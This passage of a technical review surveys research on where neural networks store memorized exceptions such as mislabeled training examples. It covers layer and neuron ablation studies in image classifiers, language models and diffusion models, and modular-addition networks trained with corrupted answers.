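### Twelve text-classification tasks

Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, studied the same question in language models. Their twelve tasks include judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating film reviews, detecting hate speech and sorting questions by topic. They gave 15% of the training examples a wrong label and trained four twelve-layer language models. These models had already learned from large amounts of text, whereas the image networks started from random weights.

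They compared four ways of locating the memory:

- Retraining works as in Maini and colleagues' test, except that the reset layers return to their state before the model learned the task. Dankers and Titov also reset runs of neighboring layers.
- Swapping replaces layers with those of a twin model trained on the correct labels.
- The gradient method asks which layers would have to change most for the model to forget the wrong labels.
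- Probing measures how well a probe on each layer can tell mislabeled examples from clean ones, and credits a layer with any improvement over the layer before.

Before relying on these methods, Dankers and Titov tested them on cases where they knew the answer. Training on the task with wrong labels could change only two layers, at the bottom, middle or top of the model, while training on a second task could change every layer. Retraining and swapping almost always picked out the right layers. The top choice of the gradient and probing methods was right just over 60% of the time, against about 17% for a random guess. For the Pythia model, the gradients did barely better than guessing, which is a further reason to give gradient accounting less weight than retraining. Dankers and Titov caution that the test suits retraining and swapping especially well, because both methods, like the test itself,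 work on whole layers.

When all layers were free to change, no single layer held the wrong labels. For most combinations of model and task, changing the most important layer altered fewer than 15% of the memorized answers. In two tasks examined closely, undoing the memorization completely required changing seven to ten of the twelve layers. Early layers generally mattered more than late ones, the opposite of the usual view about images. Later layers appeared more important under probing than under swapping and retraining. In a 24-layer model, the middle layers mattered most.

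They took two classes at a time, drew a line between the average activity of each, and tracked where the mislabeled sentences fell on it at each layer. The sentences moved gradually from their true class toward the assigned one. Replacing the bottom six layers with those of the twin model stopped this shift in every task, while replacing the top six stopped it in only a few.

This doesn't show that the bottom layers store the labels, because changing an early layer changes the input to every later one. A late layer that recognizes a particular sentence by the activity it produces might then no longer recognize it. Dankers and Titov give a partly similar explanation, that an intervention works better before the sentence's representation has moved too far from its true class.

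The better a model handled new examples of a task, the later the layers involved in memorizing its exceptions, with rank correlations between 0.54 and 0.75 depending on the measure. When sorting questions by topic, the model separated the classes early and the mislabeled questions crossed over late, which looks like later layers overriding the rule's answer. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, the mislabeled examples moved nearer to the wrong class before the model had clearly separated the two classes, so there is little sign that it computed the right answer first.

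### Readable late, stored throughout

The two sides conflict less than they seem to. Suppose an eight-layer network starts out favoring "frog" over "truck" by 6 points, and each layer shifts the score 1 point toward "truck". The two are level after six layers, "truck" takes the lead at the seventh, and it wins by 2 at the end. The prediction depth is 7, although every layer shifts the score by the same amount. Removing any one layer still leaves "truck" ahead by 1, and restoring "frog" requires removing three.

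Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders*, found that memorization is spread across layers in a similar way in networks that learn from pictures without labels. One such method trains a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same picture. To score memorization, they measured how much closer those outputs are in a network trained on that picture than in one trained without it. In a network with eight convolutional layers, the average score rose steadily from 0.091 after the first layer to 0.308 after the last. Each layer after the first added between 0.027 and 0.034, and the sixth added slightly more than the eighth, so the last layer's high score doesn't mean that it memorizes most. The 50 most memorized pictures showed the same spread. These pictures have no wrong labels, so the result concerns memorization in general more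 than exceptions to a rule.

Stephenson and colleagues' rewinding result is harder to reconcile with this account, since changing one late layer had a large effect. The last convolutional layer may account for a larger share of the memorization in a VGG16 that has memorized tens of thousands of wrong labels. Settling this would require applying the retraining test to that network and counting how many wrong labels remain memorized.

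The late switch also leaves the true class easier to recover than the network's answers suggest. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks on partly randomized labels and built a probe for each layer from the same corrupted data. For one network trained on handwritten digits, they randomized 80% of the labels, which changed about 72% of them. The network got 34% of new digits right, while probes on its later layers got over 80%. With about 36% of the labels changed, a probe on a middle layer gave the true class for more than 90% of the *training* digits. Since only about 64% of those digits kept their labels, the probe must have recovered the true class for most of the mislabeled ones.

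So these networks still contain the right answer for many of the images they get wrong. This suggests that they compute the rule's answer and later override it, rather than switching the rule off at the start. But as with any probe, later layers may not use the information it detects. Digits are also an easy case, because simple methods can classify them well from the raw image.

All these layer experiments average over many exceptions. As Dankers and Titov acknowledge, a single mislabeled sentence could depend on just one or two layers, and those layers could differ from sentence to sentence. Changing any one layer would then undo only a small share of the wrong labels, much as it would if every label were spread across the whole network.

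## Individual memorized images: how few neurons they depend on

A network's answer of "truck" for one mislabeled frog could still depend on only a few neurons. To find such neurons, Maini and colleagues trained a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels wrong, then picked 1,000 mislabeled and 1,000 correctly labeled images from the training set. For each image, they counted how many neurons they had to switch off before the network changed its answer.

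### The greedy search

For the mislabeled frog, the search goes as follows:

1. Add random noise to the picture five times, run the five copies through the network and average the outputs.
2. Score every neuron for how strongly it supports the answer "truck" without supporting the network's answers for other images.
3. Set the output of the highest-scoring neuron (in a convolutional layer, a whole channel) to zero.
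4. Repeat with the damaged network until it stops answering "truck".

The score of neuron j in layer l is the j-th component of the gradient

∇ₗ [ℓ(x, y) − L̄],

where ℓ(x, y) is the network's error on the frog x with its training label y, and L̄ is the average error on a random batch of training images. Without L̄, the search could change the answer simply by wrecking the network. The noise guards against another shortcut. Tiny, carefully chosen changes can often flip a network's answer for one exact picture, and a search that follows gradients easily finds them. An answer averaged over noisy copies is harder to flip that way.

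The greedy search takes the best neuron at each step and never reconsiders earlier choices, so a smaller set may exist. Maini and colleagues averaged each image's count over 30 training runs.

On average, removing 5.1 neurons changed the network's prediction for a mislabeled image, while a clean image required removing 15.7. For more than 90% of the mislabeled images, removing fewer than ten neurons was enough. These removals also did less harm to accuracy on the rest of the training set, which was about 10% higher than after the removals for clean images. The neurons for mislabeled and clean images were in much the same layers. Maini and colleagues conclude from these counts that each wrong label depends on a few scattered neurons.

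They also suggest using the neuron count to find wrong labels in a data set, since an image that depends on few neurons is suspicious. They measured how well this works with the AUC, the probability that a random mislabeled image is rated more suspicious than a random clean one. The neuron count scored 0.89, compared with 0.87 for an older method that flags images the network learns late and 0.93 for one that flags images the network soon forgets when training continues without them.

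### The thin-margin objection

The counts could also differ because the network favors its answer by a smaller margin on mislabeled images. Suppose that removing a well-chosen neuron always cuts the winning class's lead by 2 points. If "frog" leads by 30 points for a clean picture, 15 removals erase the lead. If "truck" leads by only 10 points for the mislabeled frog, 5 removals are enough. These counts are close to the real averages, but the memory in this example is no more concentrated than the rule.

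There is direct evidence that mislabeled images have thin margins. Theunissen, Mouton and Davel (2023), in *The Missing Margin*, define the margin of a training image x as the distance to the nearest picture x̂ for which the network's answer i ties with some other class j:

margin(x) = min |x − x̂| such that fᵢ(x̂) = fⱼ(x̂),

where f gives the score of each class. They calculated it for 10,000 training images in networks of many sizes, with 20% of the labels wrong on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10. Bigger networks had larger margins for all images, but mislabeled images kept clearly smaller margins than clean ones in the same network.

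Their explanation is that a mislabeled frog usually lies close to correctly labeled frogs. The network has to fit a boundary between them, and the distance to the nearest differently labeled picture limits how large the margin can be. They found clear support for this on MNIST and weaker support on CIFAR-10. However, their margin is a distance between pictures, while the greedy search damages the network. Their result therefore makes the objection plausible but doesn't prove that it accounts for the whole threefold difference.

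The search itself may also exaggerate the gap between 5.1 and 15.7 neurons. The neurons that matter most for a clean frog usually matter for other frogs too, so subtracting L̄ lowers their scores and pushes the search toward less important neurons. The two parts of the score conflict less for the mislabeled frog, since a neuron that favors "truck" here may hurt predictions on ordinary frogs. The smaller damage to other images is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the search removed only a third as many neurons.

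As with any ablation, a neuron whose removal changes the answer may only relay a signal, such as the green background that later layers use to recognize this particular frog. The AUC does not rule this out, because both baselines perform about as well using measures of when a network learns or forgets an image, which carry no information about location. The neuron count may measure the same general fragility as the baselines.

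Several controls would separate these readings:

- Compare mislabeled and clean images whose winning class leads by the same amount. If the mislabeled ones still need fewer removals, thin margins are not the whole reason.
- Remove random neurons from the same layers. A fragile answer should change after fairly few random removals, while an answer that depends on five particular neurons should usually survive.
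- Remove the frog's five neurons and check other mislabeled images with equally thin margins. If their answers change too, the neurons do not belong to this frog.
- Copy the five neurons' weights from a network trained with the frog's correct label. This tests whether training on the wrong label changed those neurons in particular, though the two networks must be similar enough for the swap to make sense.

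Maini and colleagues don't report a control with random neurons or one with matched margins. Their check on the rest of the training set partly substitutes for the third test, but nine tenths of that set are clean images, so the average could barely change even if the answers changed for many of the mislabeled ones.

### Removing neurons at random

An older experiment suggests what the random control might show. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with varying shares of the labels shuffled. They then switched off more and more neurons in random order and tracked accuracy on the training set. Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on true ones, although a larger share of shuffled labels did not always mean a faster loss. Adding random noise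 to every neuron's activity gave the same ranking.

Morcos and colleagues describe this as greater reliance on single directions. A direction is the activity of one neuron or of a weighted combination of neurons. They attribute this reliance to memorizing networks using more of their capacity, which makes random damage more likely to affect a part the network uses. The effect also appears without wrong labels. Among 200 networks of the same design trained on the true CIFAR-10 labels, the five that generalized best withstood the damage better than the five that generalized worst.

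This fits general fragility better than dependence on a few dedicated neurons. Suppose a wrong label depended on only five neurons and survived as long as one of them still worked. Switching off a random half of the network would remove all five only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵), so memorized labels would be unusually robust to random damage. Morcos and colleagues observed the opposite. But they compared whole networks, some of which were trained only on shuffled labels. Mislabeled and clean images within one network could behave differently.

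The number of neurons a memorized image depends on also varies with the training method. Dropout switches off a random share of neurons at each training step, so that a network cannot rely on any single neuron. Morcos and colleagues found that networks trained with dropout on shuffled labels could lose up to the share of neurons dropped in training, but beyond that they failed much faster than networks trained on true labels. They suggest that a network can preserve a memorized answer by copying it to just enough spare neurons. Batch normalization, which rescales activity within each layer, made networks more robust to losing neurons throughout the range tested.

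### Example-tied dropout

Maini and colleagues then chose the neurons for memorization in advance. Their method, example-tied dropout, divides the neurons in every layer into two groups. Generalization neurons are always active. Each training image gets a small fixed set of memorization neurons that switches on only when the network trains on that image. After training, the researchers switch off all the memorization neurons.

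The method works because the two groups of neurons learn from different images. Thousands of correctly labeled frogs train the generalization neurons to predict "frog", and one mislabeled frog has little effect on them. The mislabeled frog's own neurons are trained on few other images, so they can learn "truck" with little interference.

The table shows the percent accuracy of ResNet-9 networks before and after this step. For mislabeled images, a prediction counts as accurate if it matches the wrong label used in training.

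| Data set | Mislabeled images | Clean training images | New images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3 → 3.1 | 99.9 → 90.8 | 79.3 → 82.7 |
| MNIST | 100 → 0.1 | 100 → 99.2 | 99.0 → 99.3 |
| SVHN | 99.6 → 1.4 | 99.9 → 95.8 | 89.5 → 89.6 |

On CIFAR-10, the network retains almost none of the wrong labels. It classifies 82.7% of pictures correctly, and if the other 17.3% fell evenly on the nine other classes, it would match a randomly assigned wrong label about 1.9% of the time without remembering anything, which is not far below the observed 3.1%. At matching settings, a network with ordinary dropout and one with most of its weights removed still fitted more than 99% of the wrong labels, so using fewer neurons at a time does not explain the result.

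Most of the clean images whose labels the network no longer predicted after the switch-off were ambiguous, unusual, or wrongly labeled in the original data set, so the memorization neurons had stored atypical examples as well as the deliberate errors. Enlarging the generalization group from 10% to 60% of each layer raised accuracy after the switch-off from 84.2% to 93.0% on clean images, but also from 2.9% to 4.9% on mislabeled ones, which means the network reproduced more of the wrong labels.

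These results show that a network can keep its exceptions in separate neurons, which can be removed with little harm to the rule, but not that ordinary training produces such a network. Unlike the greedy search, which looks for existing localization, example-tied dropout imposes it. The training program also picks out the neurons for each image, so the network doesn't have to learn to recognize when an exception applies. In an ordinary network, that recognition may involve many of the same neurons as the rule.

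Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) tested example-tied dropout again in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*; Mozer was on both teams. The method removed random wrong labels well but failed when the wrong labels followed a pattern. In one test, every picture with a certain added mark had the same wrong label. The generalization neurons learned to link the mark to that label, as they would learn any other regularity, so switching off the memorization neurons did not remove the link. Example-tied dropout therefore separates what many images share from what belongs to one image, whether or not the labels are correct. Wrong labels that follow a pattern resemble families of irregular verbs in this respect.

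Maini and colleagues measured the gain on new images by comparing one network before and after the switch-off. In the retest, Schoepf and colleagues compared a network after the switch-off with a normally trained network of the same reduced size, and found a small loss on CIFAR-10. The first network got 88.0% of new images right, and the normally trained one got 89.9%. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) applies a related idea to language models.

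Schoepf and colleagues think an ordinary network is unlikely to store random wrong labels in similar places, because the images have nothing in common. An existing method for removing unwanted training data assumes that the data affect a small, concentrated set of weights. It worked for the added mark but failed badly for random labels. This is evidence against a shared region for exceptions, though each label could still have a few neurons of its own.

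### Neurons that respond to one picture

Another way to look for memorization is to ask which neurons react to one training picture far more than to all others. Wang and colleagues did this for their image encoders, which learn without labels and turn each picture into a list of numbers. Their score for a neuron u is

UnitMem(u) = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the neuron's average activity for altered copies of the picture that excites it most, and μ_rest is its average activity for all other pictures. The score is 0 if every picture excites the neuron equally and 1 if only one does.

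High-scoring neurons appeared in every layer, though the average score was lower in early layers. The pictures that activated them most strongly also tended to be pictures the encoder as a whole had memorized. In a network trained on labels, by contrast, most neurons in the later layers were more selective for a whole class than for any single picture. This makes a neuron specific to a single mislabeled picture less likely in an ordinary classifier, although the classifier in this comparison had not been trained on deliberately wrong labels.

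A strong response does not prove that the network uses the neuron. UnitMem adapts an index of how selectively a neuron responds to one class, and Morcos and colleagues had already tested that index by ablation. In their MNIST network, selectivity barely predicted how much removing a neuron mattered (rank correlation 0.095). In the CIFAR-10 networks, more selective neurons tended to matter less (correlation −0.428).

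Wang and colleagues did include a random control. They removed a tenth of the neurons in each layer of an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 and measured how accurately a simple classifier could then sort pictures using the encoder's output. Accuracy fell from 70.4% to 53.0% without the highest-scoring neurons, to about 58.1% without random ones and to 62.6% without the lowest-scoring ones. High-scoring neurons therefore matter more than average for sorting pictures in general, but the test did not measure whether removing them made the encoder forget the particular pictures that activated them strongly.

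Kasliwal, Boenisch and Dziedzic came closer to testing recall in *Localizing and Mitigating Memorization in Image Autoregressive Models* (2025). Image autoregressive models generate a picture piece by piece, and some can complete a training picture almost exactly from its beginning. In one large model, halving the weights of the top-scoring 10% of neurons in certain layers reduced the number of pictures it could complete this way from 672 to 110, with a modest loss of image quality. In another, changing the top 5% reduced the number from 75 to 26, but image quality fell much more. A tenth of the neurons is a large group, so the result doesn't show that any one picture depends on only a few.

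### Copied pictures in image generators

The smallest neuron counts come from diffusion models, which generate a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step, guided by a text prompt. Different starting noise normally gives different pictures for the same prompt, but for some prompts the model returns nearly the same training picture every time. Such a picture is an exception in the sense that the model repeats a training example where it would usually produce something new, even though no label is wrong.

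Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, searched for the neurons behind such copies in Stable Diffusion v1.4, using 500 prompts known to trigger them. They looked in the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters the picture-making part of the model, and compared each neuron's activity a for the prompt with its usual mean μ and standard deviation σ:

z = (a − μ)/σ.

The researchers first switched off neurons with extreme values of z, lowering the threshold until different starting noise no longer led to similar first steps. They then switched the neurons back on, first by layer and then one at a time, and kept in the set only those that brought the copying back.

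For exact copies, the median was 4 neurons, and for 28 prompts a single neuron was enough. Copies that repeat only a layout or an object took a median of 21, and about a third of those prompts involved 50 or more. When the researchers switched off the neurons they had found, the typical similarity between the model's exact copies and the training pictures fell from 0.83 to 0.09, on a scale where 1 means identical. Switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers left it at 0.80. This control, which the greedy search lacks, rules out the idea that any small damage would stop the copying.

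Hintersdorf and colleagues say that these neurons trigger the copying and that other parts of the model carry it out, so the neurons need not contain the pictures. Two neurons were involved in 17% of the exact copies, one for pictures of people and the other for podcast covers, so each helps copy more than one picture.

*Finding DoRI* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025), by the same five researchers and a new colleague, strengthens this caution. After the researchers removed the neurons that NeMo had identified, other inputs could still make the model reproduce nearly all the pictures. The same procedure almost never produced pictures that the model had not memorized, so the inputs were not simply supplying the pictures. Different triggers for one picture also produced different internal activity, and the sets of neurons that NeMo selected for them overlapped only about as much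 as the sets for different pictures.

Kowalczuk and colleagues conclude that memorization in these models is not local. Their evidence is strong against the view that a handful of neurons stores a picture, but it is compatible with one prompt relying on only a few neurons to produce that picture. They removed almost all the copies by retraining the whole model, but this does not prove that every part had helped to store them, since retraining can also change parts that played no role. Similarly, after the greedy search has removed the mislabeled frog's five neurons, a cropped or recolored copy of the frog might still lead the network to answer "truck" through other neurons.

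In *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026) also argue that memorization is localized, in this case in attention heads. They scored each head by how much its attention changes when the model receives the prompt. For memorized pictures, a few heads in the first four cross-attention layers stood out. Weakening the top three heads in a layer reduced copying most, weakening three random heads reduced it moderately, and weakening the bottom three hardly changed it. But the score measures the prompt's influence, so these heads may also be part of how the prompt guides the picture.

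## Modular addition with corrupted answers

Modular addition makes it easier to separate the rule a network has learned from the answers it has memorized, because researchers can write down a formula for weights that carry out the rule exactly. They can then corrupt some of the training answers and look for whatever in the trained network doesn't fit the formula. The separation is harder in an image network, because no one can write down the rule by which it recognizes a frog.

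In modular addition, the answer (m + n) mod p is the remainder after dividing m + n by p. With p = 97, for example, 60 + 50 gives 13. A network trains on some of the p² possible sums and is tested on the rest. Each number has its own input unit, so the input doesn't show that 60 is next to 61.

### Cosine weights that add

The usual network has one layer of hidden neurons:

f(m, n) = W φ(U eₘ + V eₙ),

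where eₘ is a list of p zeros with a 1 in position m, and φ is the transformation each neuron applies. Every hidden neuron therefore has three lists of p weights: u for the first number, v for the second and w for the possible answers. It adds uₘ and vₙ, applies φ, and contributes w_q φ(uₘ + vₙ) to the score of answer q. The network gives the answer with the highest total score.

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, found weights that solve the task when φ squares its input. Apart from a constant, each neuron's three lists are cosine waves of the same frequency k:

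- uₘ = cos(2πkm/p + α)
- vₙ = cos(2πkn/p + β)
- w_q = cos(2πkq/p + γ)

The frequency is the number of times the wave repeats between 0 and p. The phases α, β and γ shift the waves sideways and must satisfy α + β = γ.

To see why, call the three angles A, B and C. Squaring cos A + cos B produces, among other terms, 2 cos A cos B, which equals cos(A + B) + cos(A − B). Multiplying cos(A + B) by the output weight cos C gives ½ cos(A + B − C) + ½ cos(A + B + C). In the first of these terms the phases cancel, which leaves

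½ cos(2πk(m + n − q)/p).

This is largest when q is the correct answer, whatever the frequency. All the other terms have a leftover phase. If the phases vary randomly from neuron to neuron, those terms point in different directions and nearly cancel in a wide network.

A single frequency separates the right answer from its neighbors only slightly. With p = 97 and k = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by one scores cos(2π/97) ≈ 0.998. When the scores from all 48 nonzero frequencies are added, the correct answer gets 48 and every wrong answer gets −0.5. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) still got perfect accuracy for p = 67 with five neurons and one frequency, after placing the numbers on a circle in advance. Their larger network used several frequencies, which separates the correct answer more clearly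 without larger weights.

Trained networks come close to this solution on their own. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained 512 neurons on the complete table for p = 23. Each neuron ended up with one of the 11 possible frequencies, and the phases within each frequency group spread out evenly, so the unwanted terms canceled. A neuron's final frequency depends on its random starting weights. The frequency that starts out strongest and best aligned in phase comes to dominate the others.

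### Grokking and the cost of stored answers

When part of the table is held back, networks often learn all the training sums early and still fail on new ones. Much later in training, accuracy on new sums rises suddenly, which researchers call grokking. The cosine waves become clear in the weights around the time of this jump.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the delay as a competition between two circuits, one that stores the training answers and one that computes the rule. The storing circuit forms faster. But training with weight decay minimizes

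L = L_fit + (λ/2)‖θ‖²,

where L_fit measures the error on the training answers, ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces high scores for the right answers with small weights. If the rule is more efficient, training can reduce L further by strengthening the rule and weakening the stored answers, even after every training answer is correct.

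The rule needs the same amount of squared weight however many sums it covers, while each stored answer adds to the amount needed for storage. Suppose the rule needs 100 units and each stored answer needs 0.2. Storing the answers to 200 sums then takes 40 units, less than the rule, but storing 4,700 takes 940. The two amounts are equal at 500 sums, which would be the critical size of the data set.

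Varma and colleagues tested this on one-layer transformers with p = 113. To get networks that only memorize, they trained on completely random answers. For a given output score, these networks needed larger weights when they had more answers to store, whereas the weights of networks that had learned the rule did not depend on the number of training sums. The theory also predicted that a network that has already learned the rule should lose it if training continues on few enough sums. The networks did lose the rule, and their accuracy dropped at about the same number of training sums across the different strengths of weight decay.

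Confirmed predictions of this kind are good evidence, but weight decay can't be the full explanation, because Gromov's networks grokked without any explicit regularization. Varma and colleagues regard this as the biggest limitation of their account and suspect that gradient descent itself is also biased toward efficient circuits, though less strongly than weight decay.

Varma and colleagues' argument extends to a mix of correct and random answers, though they did not test one. The rule cannot produce a wrong answer, so the network has to memorize each one separately. With the invented figures above, storing 4,700 sums, of which 1,650 are wrong, would take 940 units, but a rule plus a list of exceptions would take only 100 + 330 = 430. If weight decay is strong enough, even the list may add more to the weight penalty than it removes from the training loss.

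### A table with 1,650 wrong answers

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, ran this experiment with p = 97 and 500 hidden neurons that square their input. They trained on half of the 9,409 sums, about 4,700. They replaced the answers to 35% of these, about 1,650, with random numbers from 0 to 96. About 17 of the replacements would be correct by chance.

Without regularization, the network learned nearly all the training answers, including the wrong ones, and got nearly all the new sums right. Doshi and colleagues call this coexistence. They varied the share of the table used for training, the share of corrupted answers, and the strength of regularization, then sorted the results into phases by accuracy. The cutoffs below are for 35% corruption.

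| Phase | Accuracy on new sums | Accuracy on training answers | Corrupted answers memorized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | at least 90% | at least 90% | most |
| Partial inversion | at least 90% | 70% to 90% | some |
| Full inversion | at least 90% | below 70% | almost none |
| Memorization | below 90% | at least 90% | most |

"Inversion" is the unusual result of higher accuracy on new sums than on the training set. It happens because the network gives the true answer even to training sums that were labeled with a wrong one. Memorization without the rule occurs when there are too few training sums or too many wrong answers. The cutoffs work less well when few answers are corrupted. With 5% corrupted, a network that ignored every wrong answer would still score 95% on the training set and count as coexistence.

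At 35% corruption, a weight decay of 5 led to partial inversion and a weight decay of 15 led to full inversion. The fully inverted network first learned all the training answers, including the wrong ones, and later lost the wrong ones, so its training accuracy fell from near 100% to about 65%. At a weight decay of 20, the network learned the rule but then lost it too, as its weights shrank toward zero.

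Doshi and colleagues also looked at the scores the network gives to possible answers for individual corrupted sums. In their examples, the wrong answer from training and the true answer both stand out in every phase. The wrong answer scores higher in coexistence, the two score about the same in partial inversion, and the true answer scores much higher in full inversion. So even when the network gives the memorized answer, it also computes the answer the rule requires, as one would expect if the exception overrides the rule.

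### Measuring how periodic a neuron is

The greedy search in image networks had to find neurons by their effect on a particular picture. For modular addition, Doshi and colleagues could rank neurons by the form of their weights alone, since the rule needs cosine waves. They break each list of weights into frequencies with a discrete Fourier transform, which gives the strength aₖ of every frequency k, and compute the inverse participation ratio

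IPR = Σ aₖ⁴ / (Σ aₖ²)².

A neuron's IPR is the average over its three lists. The value shows how far the list is concentrated on one frequency.

The transform of a list of 97 real numbers has 97 entries, but frequencies k and 97 − k describe the same wave and always have equal strength. Counting each pair once leaves 49 entries, including the constant term at k = 0. A pure cosine of strength a has an IPR of a⁴/(a²)² = 1. A flat spectrum, with all 49 strengths equal to a, has an IPR of 49a⁴/(49a²)² = 1/49, or about 0.02. With all 97 entries, these values would be 1/2 and 1/97. Using all 97 roughly halves every value but hardly affects the ranking. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024), from the same group, gives the ideal solution an IPR of 1, which is consistent with counting 49 entries.

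In the coexistence phase, the neurons' IPR values formed two peaks, one high and one low. Doshi and colleagues then removed neurons one at a time, in two different orders:

- Starting from the lowest IPR, the network lost the corrupted answers, while its accuracy on clean training sums and on new sums stayed high.
- Starting from the highest IPR, it lost accuracy on new sums and on clean training sums, but kept the corrupted answers for longer.

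If the corrupted answers were just fragile, they should have disappeared first under both orders of removal, but they outlasted the clean ones when the periodic neurons were removed first. So thin margins, which cast doubt on the neuron counts for mislabeled images, cannot explain this result.

In the partial inversion phase, removing the most periodic neurons made the network give *more* of the corrupted answers. The network must have already stored those answers, but too weakly to override the rule. Since recall improved without the periodic neurons, it does not depend on the mechanism that computes the rule.

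Doshi and colleagues found that in networks trained with little or no weight decay, the low-IPR neurons that store exceptions also help cancel the leftover terms of the cosine solution. Removing these neurons changes the scores for new sums but seldom changes which answer scores highest, so a graph of accuracy doesn't show this second role.

### How regularization removes the exceptions

Weight decay and dropout both shift the neurons toward high IPR. In full inversion, hardly any non-periodic neurons remain. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes weight decay as a threshold that a neuron must pass to survive. In the paper's networks, most neurons shrank to nothing, and those that grew concentrated on one frequency. Almost all the pressure to grow came from the clean sums. This makes sense because the same waves fit thousands of clean sums, while each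 corrupted sum requires its own adjustment.

Doshi and colleagues attribute the effect of dropout to redundancy. With 500 neurons and about 50 frequencies, each frequency can have about ten neurons, so losing a few at random does little damage to the rule, whereas the network has no spare neurons for the corrupted answers. Morcos and colleagues found that image networks trained with dropout could still memorize shuffled labels, but those networks had no rule to use instead.

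Batch normalization instead gives each neuron an adjustable multiplier. The network learned small multipliers for low-IPR, non-periodic neurons and larger ones for periodic neurons. This reduced the non-periodic neurons' output, so a network can stop giving memorized answers while the neurons that stored them remain. Part of the improvement came from training on small batches, which favored the rule even without normalization.

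These effects depend on the network's design and the loss it is trained on. In three-layer networks and one-layer transformers, only weight decay produced full inversion. With dropout, those networks mostly failed to learn the training set, and the three-layer networks with batch normalization always kept the corrupted answers. Doshi and colleagues trained most of their networks to minimize squared error. With cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, their networks needed much more regularization to ignore the corrupted answers. Wang, Yao and colleagues used cross-entropy with 10% of the answers corrupted. Without weight decay, their network memorized everything and failed on new sums, and coexistence appeared only with a small amount of weight decay.

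### Width, and which answers come first

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, made the problem harder. They used p = 113, trained on half the table and corrupted up to 80% of the training answers. At 80%, only about 1,280 of some 6,400 training sums have correct answers, and those 1,280 make up a tenth of the whole table. Their hidden neurons mostly use ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

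The width of the hidden layer ranged from 17 to 4,097 neurons. As width increased, the error on new sums first rose and then fell, a pattern called double descent. The error peaks near the width at which the network can just fit every training answer. At that width, the network has to use nearly all its capacity to fit the wrong answers, so it learns the rule less well, while wider networks have enough capacity to do both. Stronger weight decay moved the peak to larger widths, which fits this explanation, because weight decay reduces how much a network of a given size can store.

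For networks that square their input, accuracy on new sums stopped improving beyond a certain width. Doshi and colleagues found a similar pattern. With 5,000 neurons instead of 500, their squaring networks generalized slightly worse and their ReLU networks much better. Squaring gives the same output for a total and its negative, and Liu and Lu suggest that this symmetry limits how a network can memorize wrong answers without disrupting the rule.

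At the very start of training, the networks fitted the corrupted answers faster than the clean ones. Image networks usually learn the true classes first, helped by the features that pictures of one class share. Clean sums in modular addition lack this advantage because, for a fixed first number, every second number gives a different answer, so the first number alone provides no information about the answer. Random answers are less evenly spread, and some repeat for the same first number. If 60 + 5 and 60 + 31 both have the wrong answer 12, the network can improve on both by linking 60 to 12. Wang, Yao and colleagues attribute the corrupted sums' head start to such repeats.

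Liu and Lu offer a more general explanation. They write the rate at which the error on the corrupted examples falls, per example, as

sₙ = ⟨∇Lₙ, ∇L_c + ∇Lₙ⟩ / |Dₙ|,

where ∇Lₙ and ∇L_c are the gradients from the corrupted and clean examples, |Dₙ| is the number of corrupted examples, and the angle brackets measure how far the two directions agree. The corresponding rate for clean examples was lower at first. They argue that because the corrupted group is smaller, each of its members receives a stronger push when every update uses the whole training set.

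As evidence that this early lead extends beyond arithmetic, they trained a network on MNIST with 5% of the labels corrupted. After one pass through the data, it gave 10.87% of the corrupted digits their assigned labels and got 2.86% of the clean ones right. But this difference could arise without any memorization. The network would then misclassify 97.14% of the corrupted digits, just as it did the clean ones, and if the corrupted labels are spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, it would match them by chance in 97.14/9 = 10.8% of cases. The same calculation predicts 6.0% after the second pass, compared with an observed 6.47%. The early lead therefore seems well supported for modular addition but not for images.

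### Keeping one frequency in each neuron

At 80% corruption, the network's answers to new sums are often wrong, and it might seem never to have learned the rule. Liu and Lu checked this with frequency filtering. For each hidden neuron, they

1. find the strongest frequency in its output weights w;
2. keep only that frequency in u, v and w;
3. put everything they removed into a second, residual network.

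The network with only the strongest frequencies got almost all new sums right. The residual network still gave many of the corrupted answers and did badly on new sums. So the original network had learned the rule from a tenth of the table, but its memory of the wrong answers outweighed the rule in its output.

The filter did not supply the rule on its own. It forces every neuron into a cosine wave, but the waves perform the addition only if their phases also satisfy α + β = γ. In the filtered neurons they approximately did, although the match got worse with more corruption. This match must come from training, because the filter leaves the phases of the waves it keeps unchanged. In another check, Liu and Lu replaced ReLU with squaring after training, without changing the weights. Accuracy on new sums stayed the same or improved, and the network gave fewer of the corrupted answers.

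The filter also improved networks trained on entirely correct answers, and it raised squaring networks above their previous limit. So it removes other imperfections as well as memorized answers, and the gain in accuracy does not isolate the effect of memorization.

The weights of the filtered and residual networks add up to the original weights, but their outputs don't add up to the original output, because each neuron transforms its total input and then multiplies the result by an output weight. Suppose a neuron squares its input. The kept frequency contributes 3 to its input and 2 to its output weight, and the other frequencies together contribute 1 to each. The original neuron contributes (2 + 1) × (3 + 1)² = 48 to the output. It contributes 2 × 3² = 18 in the filtered network and 1 × 1² = 1 in the residual network. The missing 29 comes from combinations of the kept frequency with the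 others, which are in neither network. Some of the memory could lie in those combinations.

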